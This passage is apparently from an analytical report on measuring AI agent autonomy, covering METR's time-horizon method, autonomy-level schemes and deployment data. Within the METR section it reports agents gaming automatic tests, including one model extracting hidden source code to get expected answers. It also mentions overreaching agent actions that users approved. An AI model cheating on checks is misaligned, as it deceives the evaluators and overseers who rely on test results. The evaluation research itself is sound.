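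These scales measure independence only indirectly. The experts put the agents of 2024 at Level 2 for metacognition because the agents had trouble monitoring and adjusting their own reasoning. The robotics scale rates robots by how predictable their surroundings are, how long their tasks last and how well they cope with surprises. Autonomous delivery robots are among the most advanced on that scale, but they are also at Level 2 because they work in structured environments on tasks people define in advance.

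The OECD has since compared its nine scales with the requirements of different occupations to estimate each occupation's exposure to AI over the next five to ten years. The smaller the gap between current AI and a job's requirements, the greater the potential exposure. But much of a caretaker's or an office manager's value lies in noticing what needs doing before anyone complains. Because none of the scales measures initiative, the comparison could make such jobs look easier to automate than they are.

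### Is autonomy a property of the model?

There is a good argument for leaving autonomy out of these batteries. Two people who test the same model should get about the same result, but a model's autonomy depends heavily on its scaffold and on what the user permits. A scale that counted permitted autonomy as capability would have recorded a jump in AI progress when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, although no model had improved.

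Comparisons with people would also be difficult. A percentile makes sense for a memory test because everyone can take it under the same conditions. But how independently people work depends on their employer. A junior accountant may need a signature for a payment that a senior partner can make alone, even if both are equally good at accounting.

The part of this argument about scaffolds would also count against measuring competence, which depends on the scaffold too. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the intelligence people attribute to a model depends on the software around it, and they compare this to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after receiving a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose how its parts work, and partly because testing the model alone would not represent performance in use. If that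 is acceptable for measuring intelligence, it should also work for autonomy, as long as the tester reports the scaffold with the result.

The part about permission is stronger, because a model deserves no credit for freedom that a user granted it. But a tester can give every model the same freedom, and the models may then behave differently. Suppose two models receive the same brief, tools and permissions for a weekend. One finishes the job, while the other stops after ten minutes to ask a question that it could have answered by reading the project's files. Neither permission nor the scaffold can explain the difference. A cognitive profile might not predict it either, because, as Presgraves argues, a system can have all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties without exercising them autonomously.

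Presgraves's discussion of ChatGPT, a reactive product built around a highly capable model, shows why the conditions have to be equal. Someone who observed only the product could easily conclude that the model lacked initiative, even though its designers had given it few opportunities to show any.

Even a controlled comparison might not give a stable answer, because a model that works steadily under one set of instructions may stop to ask questions under another. A single autonomy score could therefore depend too much on the tester's wording, which is a reason to test several sets of instructions and publish the spread of results. Competence tests need similar care, since Burnell and colleagues note that a system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps.

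The model behind OpenAI's October results would presumably do very well on the mathematics in any of these batteries. But a university department could not tell from those scores whether the model, given an account and a free week, would start on a problem or wait for someone to assign one.

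## METR's time horizon

The cognitive batteries test planning, memory and self-monitoring separately. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, instead gives an AI agent a whole piece of work and leaves it alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or computing. METR reports the result as a time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and its graph of time horizons against release dates became well known. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer calling the benchmark many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal.

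### Timing people

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (an ordinary average would give two and a half). For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.

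METR does not count people's failed attempts when it measures a task's length, although people failed almost half of their attempts at tasks longer than a minute. It left these out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28–47%.

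A task's length also depends on how well the person doing it knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

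### Fitting the curve

METR runs each agent on each task several times and converts every score to a pass or a fail. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

*t* is the human time for a task, and *p(t)* is the agent's predicted chance of success. The two remaining numbers, *h* and *β*, are the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope, *β*, describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The change in the odds of success depends only on the ratio between two task lengths, so going from 10 minutes to 20 reduces the odds by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

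Suppose an agent attempts three tasks ten times each. It passes a one-hour task eight times, a four-hour task five times and a 16-hour task twice. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, then even, then 1 to 4. Making a task four times as long divides the odds by four, so *β* is 1. The 50% horizon is four hours and the 80% horizon is one hour.

A second agent might have the same 50% horizon but a *β* of 2. Its 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), would be two hours. It would pass the one-hour task about 94% of the time and the 16-hour task about 6% of the time. Someone who wants to hand over short jobs without checking them should prefer the second agent, though the two look identical on a graph of 50% horizons. Real agents are more like the first, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

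Because METR fits one simple curve to tasks from one second to more than 20 hours, better results on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. In a research note on modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's record to show success on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

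### Estimates and doubling times

These estimates come from different versions of the analysis and task suite, so the table is only a rough guide to the growth.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

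Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's figure for the period after 2023 is shorter, at 129 days with an interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Forecasters use this trend to predict when AI will automate AI research.

The individual horizons are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is so wide because the benchmark is nearly saturated, meaning the model could already do most of the tasks.

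METR has tried to keep ahead of the models by adding tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but these were soon too few. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran the newer Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

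*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a larger revision in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But models are improving at this too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

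### What a 12-hour horizon means

METR explains that its time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, using the time they take people as the unit. It says that a 12-hour horizon does not mean an agent can work for 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Two agents that pass the same tasks have the same horizon, even if one is slower. How long agents run in actual use is a separate measurement.

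An agent cannot lengthen its time horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A long task for METR is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who knew which third a job belonged to could be much more confident about whether to delegate it than the horizon alone would justify.

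The time horizon does not measure initiative, because every run begins with an instruction. Presgraves describes it as a measure of "directed" autonomy, or how much a system can accomplish once someone has told it to act. In this report's terms, METR gives every agent the same high level of permitted autonomy, supplies the goal and records whether the agent reaches it.

### Clean goals and automatic scoring

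The most common criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. The instructions are clear, the agent has everything it needs, and a program can check the answer, whereas real projects have vague aims and depend on other people. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, although even the messier tasks had to be tidy enough for a program to score.

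One weakness METR observed was that agents struggled when they had to seek out relevant information themselves, which is a small act of initiative within an assigned task. A task suite that puts all the necessary information in the instructions will tend to hide this weakness.

Automatic scoring creates a further problem, because developers train models on tasks that a program can check. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on such tasks. METR (2026) mostly concedes the point in a note on the measure's limitations by one of the paper's main authors. The note explains that avoiding any overestimate would require building more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard. METR has also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge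 the work as a whole.

Agents can also pass automatic tests by cheating. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. The problem extends beyond one model. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. An agent that copies the answer works without help just as one that solves the problem does, so rejecting its run lowers the horizon even though the agent was no less autonomous.

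Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons are now much longer on benchmarks than in the workplace. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is not entirely fair to METR, because the long horizons are other people's estimates for newer models, based on a separate index of benchmark scores. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, so some of the gap is probably real.

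METR does not claim that its numbers apply to all work. It estimates that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. It also found similar exponential growth in other fields. The critic from the Transformer article replied in a later comment there that the benchmarks for those fields share the same faults, including guessed task lengths and AI companies training aggressively for them, which would make the agreement between the trends weaker evidence than it looks.

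### Few long tasks and an uneven ruler

The longest tasks have the most influence on the estimates for the best models, but they are the least well measured. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, as the highest of several rough guesses usually is. Correcting for this might shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

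A few tasks can therefore change the headline figure. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems that the model was exceptionally good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems.

METR's main reply is that the trend matters more than any single point. An unusually easy set of tasks lengthens every model's horizon, but if it multiplies them all by the same number, the doubling time doesn't change. An independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler supports this. Plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, however, which could still affect the trend.

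Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that tasks get barely harder for AI between two minutes and 30 minutes, and steadily harder after that. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's graph thus need not represent equal gains in ability, though Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

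### Autonomy as the hardest task an agent can finish

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, object to human time for a different reason, which is that it mixes a task's difficulty with differences in people's ability. They measure a task's complexity by the number of distinct steps in it. To count the steps, they take a record of an agent's clicks and commands and group the actions into meaningful units, such as "edit layout and theme". An agent's autonomy level is then the highest complexity at which it succeeds at or above a chosen rate:

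$$\text{Autonomy} = \max\{k \mid SR(k) \geq H\}$$

In this formula, *k* is the number of steps, *SR(k)* is the success rate on tasks with that many steps, and *H* is the required success rate. If an agent passes 95% of one-step tasks, 85% of two-step tasks and 70% of three-step tasks, its autonomy level is 2 when *H* is 80% and 1 when *H* is 90%.

The formula works well when success falls steadily with complexity. If the same agent also passed 82% of four-step tasks, its level would be 4, even though it was unreliable on three-step tasks. Something like this could happen, since Wang and colleagues report that agents had particular trouble with simpler tasks that involved finding information or coordinating with others. Counting steps also ignores how hard each one is, and a proof can depend on a single very difficult step. As a check, Wang and colleagues used a language model to compare tasks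 at neighbouring levels, and it rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

Their study compares 43 benchmarks with 1,016 occupations in the United States, so it covers much more varied work than METR's. The benchmarks represent little of that work. Most of their tasks involve computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment, and only 1.4% of the tasks involve management.

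The autonomy level is meant as practical advice. If an agent's success rate on a whole job is too low, the user should break the job into simpler parts and assign those instead. The level therefore indicates how much autonomy it makes sense to permit, much like "unlocking" in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*.

### Is this autonomy or competence?

For both the time horizon and the autonomy level, "autonomous" describes work that an agent completes without human help. No run includes human help, so it cannot explain why one agent scores higher than another. Only the difficulty of the tasks and the agent's success vary. On that reading, both measure task competence when no human help is available.

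That condition matters more than it may seem to. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs by two OpenAI models. An early version of GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 runs, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though the tasks it failed were harder. A supervisor might have prevented many of these failures with a single remark, such as "try something else" or "keep going". A test of short questions would hardly detect such failures. Long unattended tasks measure some of what an agent needs to be autonomous, including persistence and the ability to recover from mistakes.

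Both measures fail to separate these abilities from ordinary skill. An agent may fail a four-hour task because it cannot do the mathematics or because it stops after ten minutes, and its score is the same either way. The measures also give no credit for knowing when to ask for help. In January 2026, METR's suite had no tasks in which an agent exchanged messages with a person. METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that a three-year horizon could therefore mean doing a three-year project either with a manager's usual feedback or entirely alone.

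A tester could separate skill from independence by running the same tasks with and without a person available to answer questions. Suppose two agents each pass half of their four-hour tasks alone, but with help one passes 90% and the other 55%. Both have a 50% time horizon of four hours, but the first agent loses much more by working alone. A company that could spare someone to answer questions would do better with the first agent.

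## Levels defined by the user's role and by permission

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, describes a test of roughly this kind. A person stands by while an agent works and gives it more help each round until it succeeds. The test is part of a larger proposal that treats autonomy as something developers choose, not as a sign of how capable their agent is.

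### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. Even when the model, tools and environment are fixed, developers can choose when the agent stops to ask and what it decides alone.

The paper treats agency as separate from autonomy. In practice, agency depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. One that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

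Lassiter and Bent note that other schemes grade autonomy by how well the agent performs or, like Google DeepMind's table, by the agent's role. Feng and colleagues grade it by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts their five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. It traces the much older idea of numbering the stages between human and machine control to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely.

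### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one imagined agent that can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer's graphical interface. The user asks it to help explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At Level 1, the user is an *operator*. The user breaks the question into parts and decides to read reports first and look for data later. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine and summarises a report when the user clicks a button. It acts only if the user invokes it or approves the action.

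At Level 2, the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, then assigns the reading to the agent and keeps the data analysis. The two work in parallel. When the agent runs into a paywall, it reports the problem, and the user decides to skip the article. The user can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

At Level 3, the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks the user which areas of the literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. A user who dislikes a step in the plan may have to ask the agent to change it rather than edit it directly.

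At Level 4, the user is an *approver*. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments, chooses its own datasets and interrupts only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off. A Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report before writing it, while a Level 4 agent proposes a casual, bullet-pointed document and asks for a yes or no.

At Level 5, the user is an *observer*. The agent produces the whole report without asking anything, and if something blocks it, it keeps trying or finds a way around. The user can only read a log of its activity and press an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They say exceptions might include sealed-off environments and material so complex that human help would make the result worse.

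The examples from June 2025 include Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3, the coding agent Devin at Level 4, and The AI Scientist, a system for automated research, at Level 5.

### Planning, asking and interrupting

The levels combine at least three things: who plans the work, how often the agent asks for something, and whether the user can step in. These change together in the example, but they don't have to. In Claude Code's default mode, the developer approves every edit (Level 1), the model can do most of the planning (Level 3 or 4), and the developer can take over and edit the files (Level 2). In auto mode, the agent may finish a job without involving anyone, as at Level 5, but the developer can still switch modes during a session, a form of control which Level 5 doesn't allow.

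It seems wrong to treat an agent as more independent because its user can't intervene. An employee who never needs to call the manager is just as independent if the manager can step in at any time.

Initiative does not increase with level either. The Level 1 agent suggests search queries that nobody requested, while the Level 5 agent writes exactly the report that the user ordered. Feng and colleagues describe a Level 3 agent as taking initiative in planning and carrying out its work, but Castelfranchi would class this as executive autonomy because it concerns the means to someone else's goal.

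Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the levels to 30 widely used products. They relied on public documents and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. Many products covered a range of levels:

| Product or type | Level |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat with an assistant | 1 |
| "Deep research" in the same assistant | 3–5 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 |
| Browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet | 4–5 |
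| HubSpot's Breeze, while a business sets it up | 1–3 |
| Breeze, once changes in the data trigger it | 5 |

A level therefore describes one way of using a product, not the product itself, as with SAE International's driving levels. Staufer and colleagues add that users of a product with a wide range of levels may not anticipate which requests will lead to real-world actions. The definition of a user is also hard to apply to Breeze, because a database change can start the work without anyone making a request at that moment.

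### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency, a non-profit such as METR or a company could issue "autonomy certificates". Each would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, because either change could affect when the agent involves its user.

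Other developers could use the certificates to decide which agents to combine. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. Safety testers could also use the certificates to focus on long-term planning at Levels 4 and 5, and on the agent's decisions about when to ask the user at Levels 2 and 3.

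Products with adjustable autonomy would be awkward to certify. A certificate for Claude Code would have to reflect its most permissive mode, even for a developer who approves every edit, unless Anthropic offered a version without that mode.

### What the assisted evaluation measures

A certifier also needs a way to check an agent's level. For this, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation":

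1. The tester chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, *T*. The agent first works alone, and if it reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is at Level 5.
2. If it falls short, the tester repeats the tasks with a standby user, either a person or another AI agent. At first this user only does what a Level 4 user would, such as approving or rejecting actions. In the next round the user also gives advice, as at Level 3, and the involvement keeps increasing until the agent reaches *T*.
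3. The user keeps a log of the help given, and the tester assigns a level based on the log from the successful round.

An agent at Level 1 would need five rounds, so the tester can save money by starting at the level that seems most likely and moving up or down from there.

However, this procedure finds the least help an agent needs, which depends on the agent's competence. Suppose *T* is 80%, and two agents have the same scaffold, with the same rules about when to stop and ask. The first completes 85% of the tasks alone, so it is at Level 5. The second completes 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 82% with advice, so it is at Level 3. Their developers made the same design decisions, so by Feng and colleagues' definition the agents should be equally autonomous. The second gets a lower level because its model is weaker. Raising *T* to 90% would also drop the first agent below Level 5, even though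 the agent had not changed.

Design does affect the result, since a highly skilled agent that waits for advice before every step would get nowhere in the first round, when nobody would answer. A Level 3 rating could therefore describe either a skilled agent that stops to ask or a poor one that presses on and makes mistakes. Feng and colleagues suggest that a developer could cite a Level 3 autonomy case as evidence that an agent is safe in some high-stakes settings, because it will consult the user before acting. But a poor agent with the same rating might act without consulting the user.

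Part of the problem is that they say an evaluation should measure how much involvement an agent *requests*, but their procedure measures how much it *needs*, by raising the user's involvement until the agent has enough. A tester could use the logs to report the two separately, by counting how often the agent asked for help and how often it succeeded.

The same mixture appears in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which has a language model score an agent's autonomy. The score falls when the user has to steer the agent, but it also depends on how much of the work the agent completes. An assisted evaluation could usefully borrow its rule against penalising an agent for asking about essential facts that only the user could supply.

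### One click short of full autonomy

Many companies' safety frameworks set thresholds based on whether an agent can complete a dangerous task autonomously. Feng and colleagues object that this test can miss agents that are almost as dangerous. They imagine a Level 5 agent that can earn money entirely by itself and a Level 4 agent that fails to do so alone. They argue that the two carry similar risks if the Level 4 agent would succeed once a user gave a simple approval, even though it might be rated safer under such a framework.

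Whether this is right depends on who gives the approval. Someone who wants to commit fraud will click "approve", so requiring approval does not prevent misuse. An attentive user might stop an agent from committing fraud by mistake, but users often pay little attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a real preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

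This makes a Level 4 certificate less reassuring, since the agent will ask for approval but the user may never refuse it. The results from each round of an assisted evaluation would be more informative than the final level. If an agent succeeded at a dangerous task 20% of the time alone and 90% of the time with a few clicks from a user, a risk assessor would have good reason to treat it much like an agent that needed no clicks.

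### Separate scales for capability and permission

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate competence and autonomy on separate scales. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil and designed their scheme for the staff who review its AI projects. The competence scale describes what a system can do, and the autonomy scale describes what the company allows it to do.

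| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called, like a pattern-recognition model | "Hands on": a person calls the agent for one small task |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | "Instructions on": the agent advises and people act |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | "Eyes on": the agent carries out a workflow under supervision |
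| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work towards a goal | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but don't approve each step |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | "Mind off": people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions |

A reviewer first assesses the system's capability, which sets the highest autonomy it may have. A C3 system, for example, can have at most A3. The reviewer then applies the company's existing risk questionnaire and, if the risk is unacceptable, considers a lower autonomy level. A system that is too risky even at A1 has to be redesigned.

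Zheng and colleagues compare this to workplaces, where an employee may be able to do something but still need a manager's approval. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, similarly treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its surroundings. A robot that can work alone in a warehouse has the same abilities in a care home, but it should not automatically have the same authority there.

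### The data engineering agent

One of Zheng and colleagues' two examples is a system that looks after sensor data from drilling equipment. When an employee asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent passes the request to one specialised agent that looks for missing data, then to another that reads the logs to work out what went wrong. It then has a third agent start a "backfill" job to fill in the missing data.

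Each specialised agent is at C3 and usually reasons for only three or four steps before it finishes. The whole system is at C4 because it breaks a broad goal into parts and coordinates the agents that carry them out. It does not reach C5 because it does not continuously monitor itself and adapt.

C4 would permit A4, but ExxonMobil runs the system at A3. A person monitors the results and approves important actions, because an unchecked backfill job could waste computing power or corrupt other data that depends on the same source. Zheng and colleagues would also accept A2, where the system recommends repairs and people make them. The company could move between A2 and A3 as its confidence in the system changed, without reassessing the system's capability.

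Their reasons for choosing A3 don't fully fit together. They justify it partly by describing the repairs as reversible, yet they also worry that a bad repair could silently lower data quality. Reversibility is of little use if nobody notices the damage. Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and the cost of undoing it, not on who approved it. Human approval may therefore prevent a bad backfill, but it doesn't make one easier to reverse.

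The second example is an assistant for oilfield engineers, who have about 20,000 field reports to review each year. It is at C3 but has only A2, because engineers cannot undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues present the two cases as evidence that the scheme manages risk. But they give no figures for errors or accidents at different levels, so the cases mainly show that reviewers can apply the scheme.

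They also do not specify how much evidence would justify a promotion from A2 to A3. *ARC* is more specific, requiring more hours under supervision, fewer human interventions and more reliable fallbacks before a robot can have more autonomy. But the number of interventions is imperfect evidence, because it also falls when supervisors stop paying attention.

### Can a weaker system have more freedom?

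Zheng and colleagues limit permission by capability, but they also write that a less capable system may receive more freedom than a highly capable one if its scope is narrow enough. The two claims are compatible in one sense, since a C3 system at A3 has more freedom than the data engineering agent would have at A2.

The limit causes problems for very simple systems. A script that backs up a company's files every night has no more than C1 capability, so it can have at most A1, where it runs only when a person calls it. Yet companies routinely let such scripts run unattended, usually with good reason.

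The script fits none of the scheme's allowed levels because, from A1 to A5, human involvement decreases while the scope of the work grows from one small task to the whole organisation. No level covers a small task done without supervision. Google DeepMind's autonomy table has a similar gap.

Safin and Balta avoid this by using two axes. They adapt Feng and colleagues' five levels for autonomy and add five levels of agency, meaning what a system can perceive and affect. A system at the lowest agency level can only work with information that someone supplies. At the third level it can read outside sources but not change them, and at the fifth it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. One of their examples is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. It has high autonomy but cannot alter any official record. It could still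 do harm if it misstates a law, since people may act on its summaries.

Safin and Balta regard the two axes as dependent on each other in practice. The less people check an agent's work, the fewer mistakes they can correct, so the agent's reach has to stay within what its model can handle alone. This suggests a better version of Zheng and colleagues' limit, in which a system's capability should restrict the *combination* of freedom and reach rather than freedom alone. The backup script could then run unattended if it could only copy files, while a much more capable agent with access to the company's bank account might need approval for every payment.

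### Reading autonomy from the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, propose to find out what freedom an agent has by reading the code of its scaffold, without running it. This is cheaper than a live test and avoids the risk that the agent will do damage during one. They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source software for creating agents. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes:

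| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Restricted internet access, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the host computer | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set end to the interactions | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
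| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Many of the ratings come from individual settings in the code. For example, AutoGen's "human_input_mode" can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never". A developer can move an agent from the lowest autonomy rating to the highest on this attribute by changing that one word, so this part of an agent's autonomy is a design choice. Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who choose the defaults strongly influence how much autonomy agents have.

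Five of the ten applications received the highest rating for actions, environment and human involvement together. Some of these were platforms for building agents with different degrees of autonomy, so their ratings do not describe every agent built on them.

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues consider substantial, but agreement about actions was poor. They attribute the poor agreement to developers who add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software. The way kappa is calculated may also partly explain it, because kappa can be low even when raters usually agree if most items get the same rating, and eight of the ten applications got the same final rating for actions.

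Agents made of several smaller agents are particularly hard to rate. Cihon and colleagues list one such application, Dream Team, among those that never consult the user, but they also write that one of its component agents requires human input. They are also inconsistent about observability, for which five applications have the lowest autonomy rating in their table but none do in their text.

The method requires access to the code, which outsiders often lack. Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 products they examined were fully closed-source. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, could not inspect the internal permission rules of any of the five commercial agents they studied because they lacked access to the code. In open-source software, the settings to look for vary between frameworks and go out of date. For example, Microsoft has stopped adding features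 to AutoGen and is moving customers to a successor, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework*.

Code inspection can reveal how much autonomy an agent is permitted, but not how much the agent or its user will exercise. It could still help to identify initiative. If an OpenClaw agent warns its owner about an expiring certificate, its files would show whether the checklist mentioned certificates, but not whether the agent would have given the warning without being told to look. Cihon and colleagues connect initiative with the goals an agent pursues, but leave those goals out of their ratings because the goals depend on the model and the conditions in which it runs.

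## How much autonomy deployed agents use

Finding out how independently an agent works in practice requires observing people using it, and the company that runs the agent is usually best placed to do this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026.

The data come from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but nearly all of the work is programming. The API data cover agents from thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot tell which requests belong to the same session, so it analysed them one tool call (a single request by the model to use a tool) at a time.

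### How long Claude works before it stops

Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code mainly by the length of a turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The figure had fallen to about 42 minutes by the time Anthropic published the study in February.

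Turn length rose smoothly, even though Anthropic released new models during those months. If turn length depended only on capability, each release should have produced a jump. Anthropic suggests that regular users were also starting to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product kept improving.

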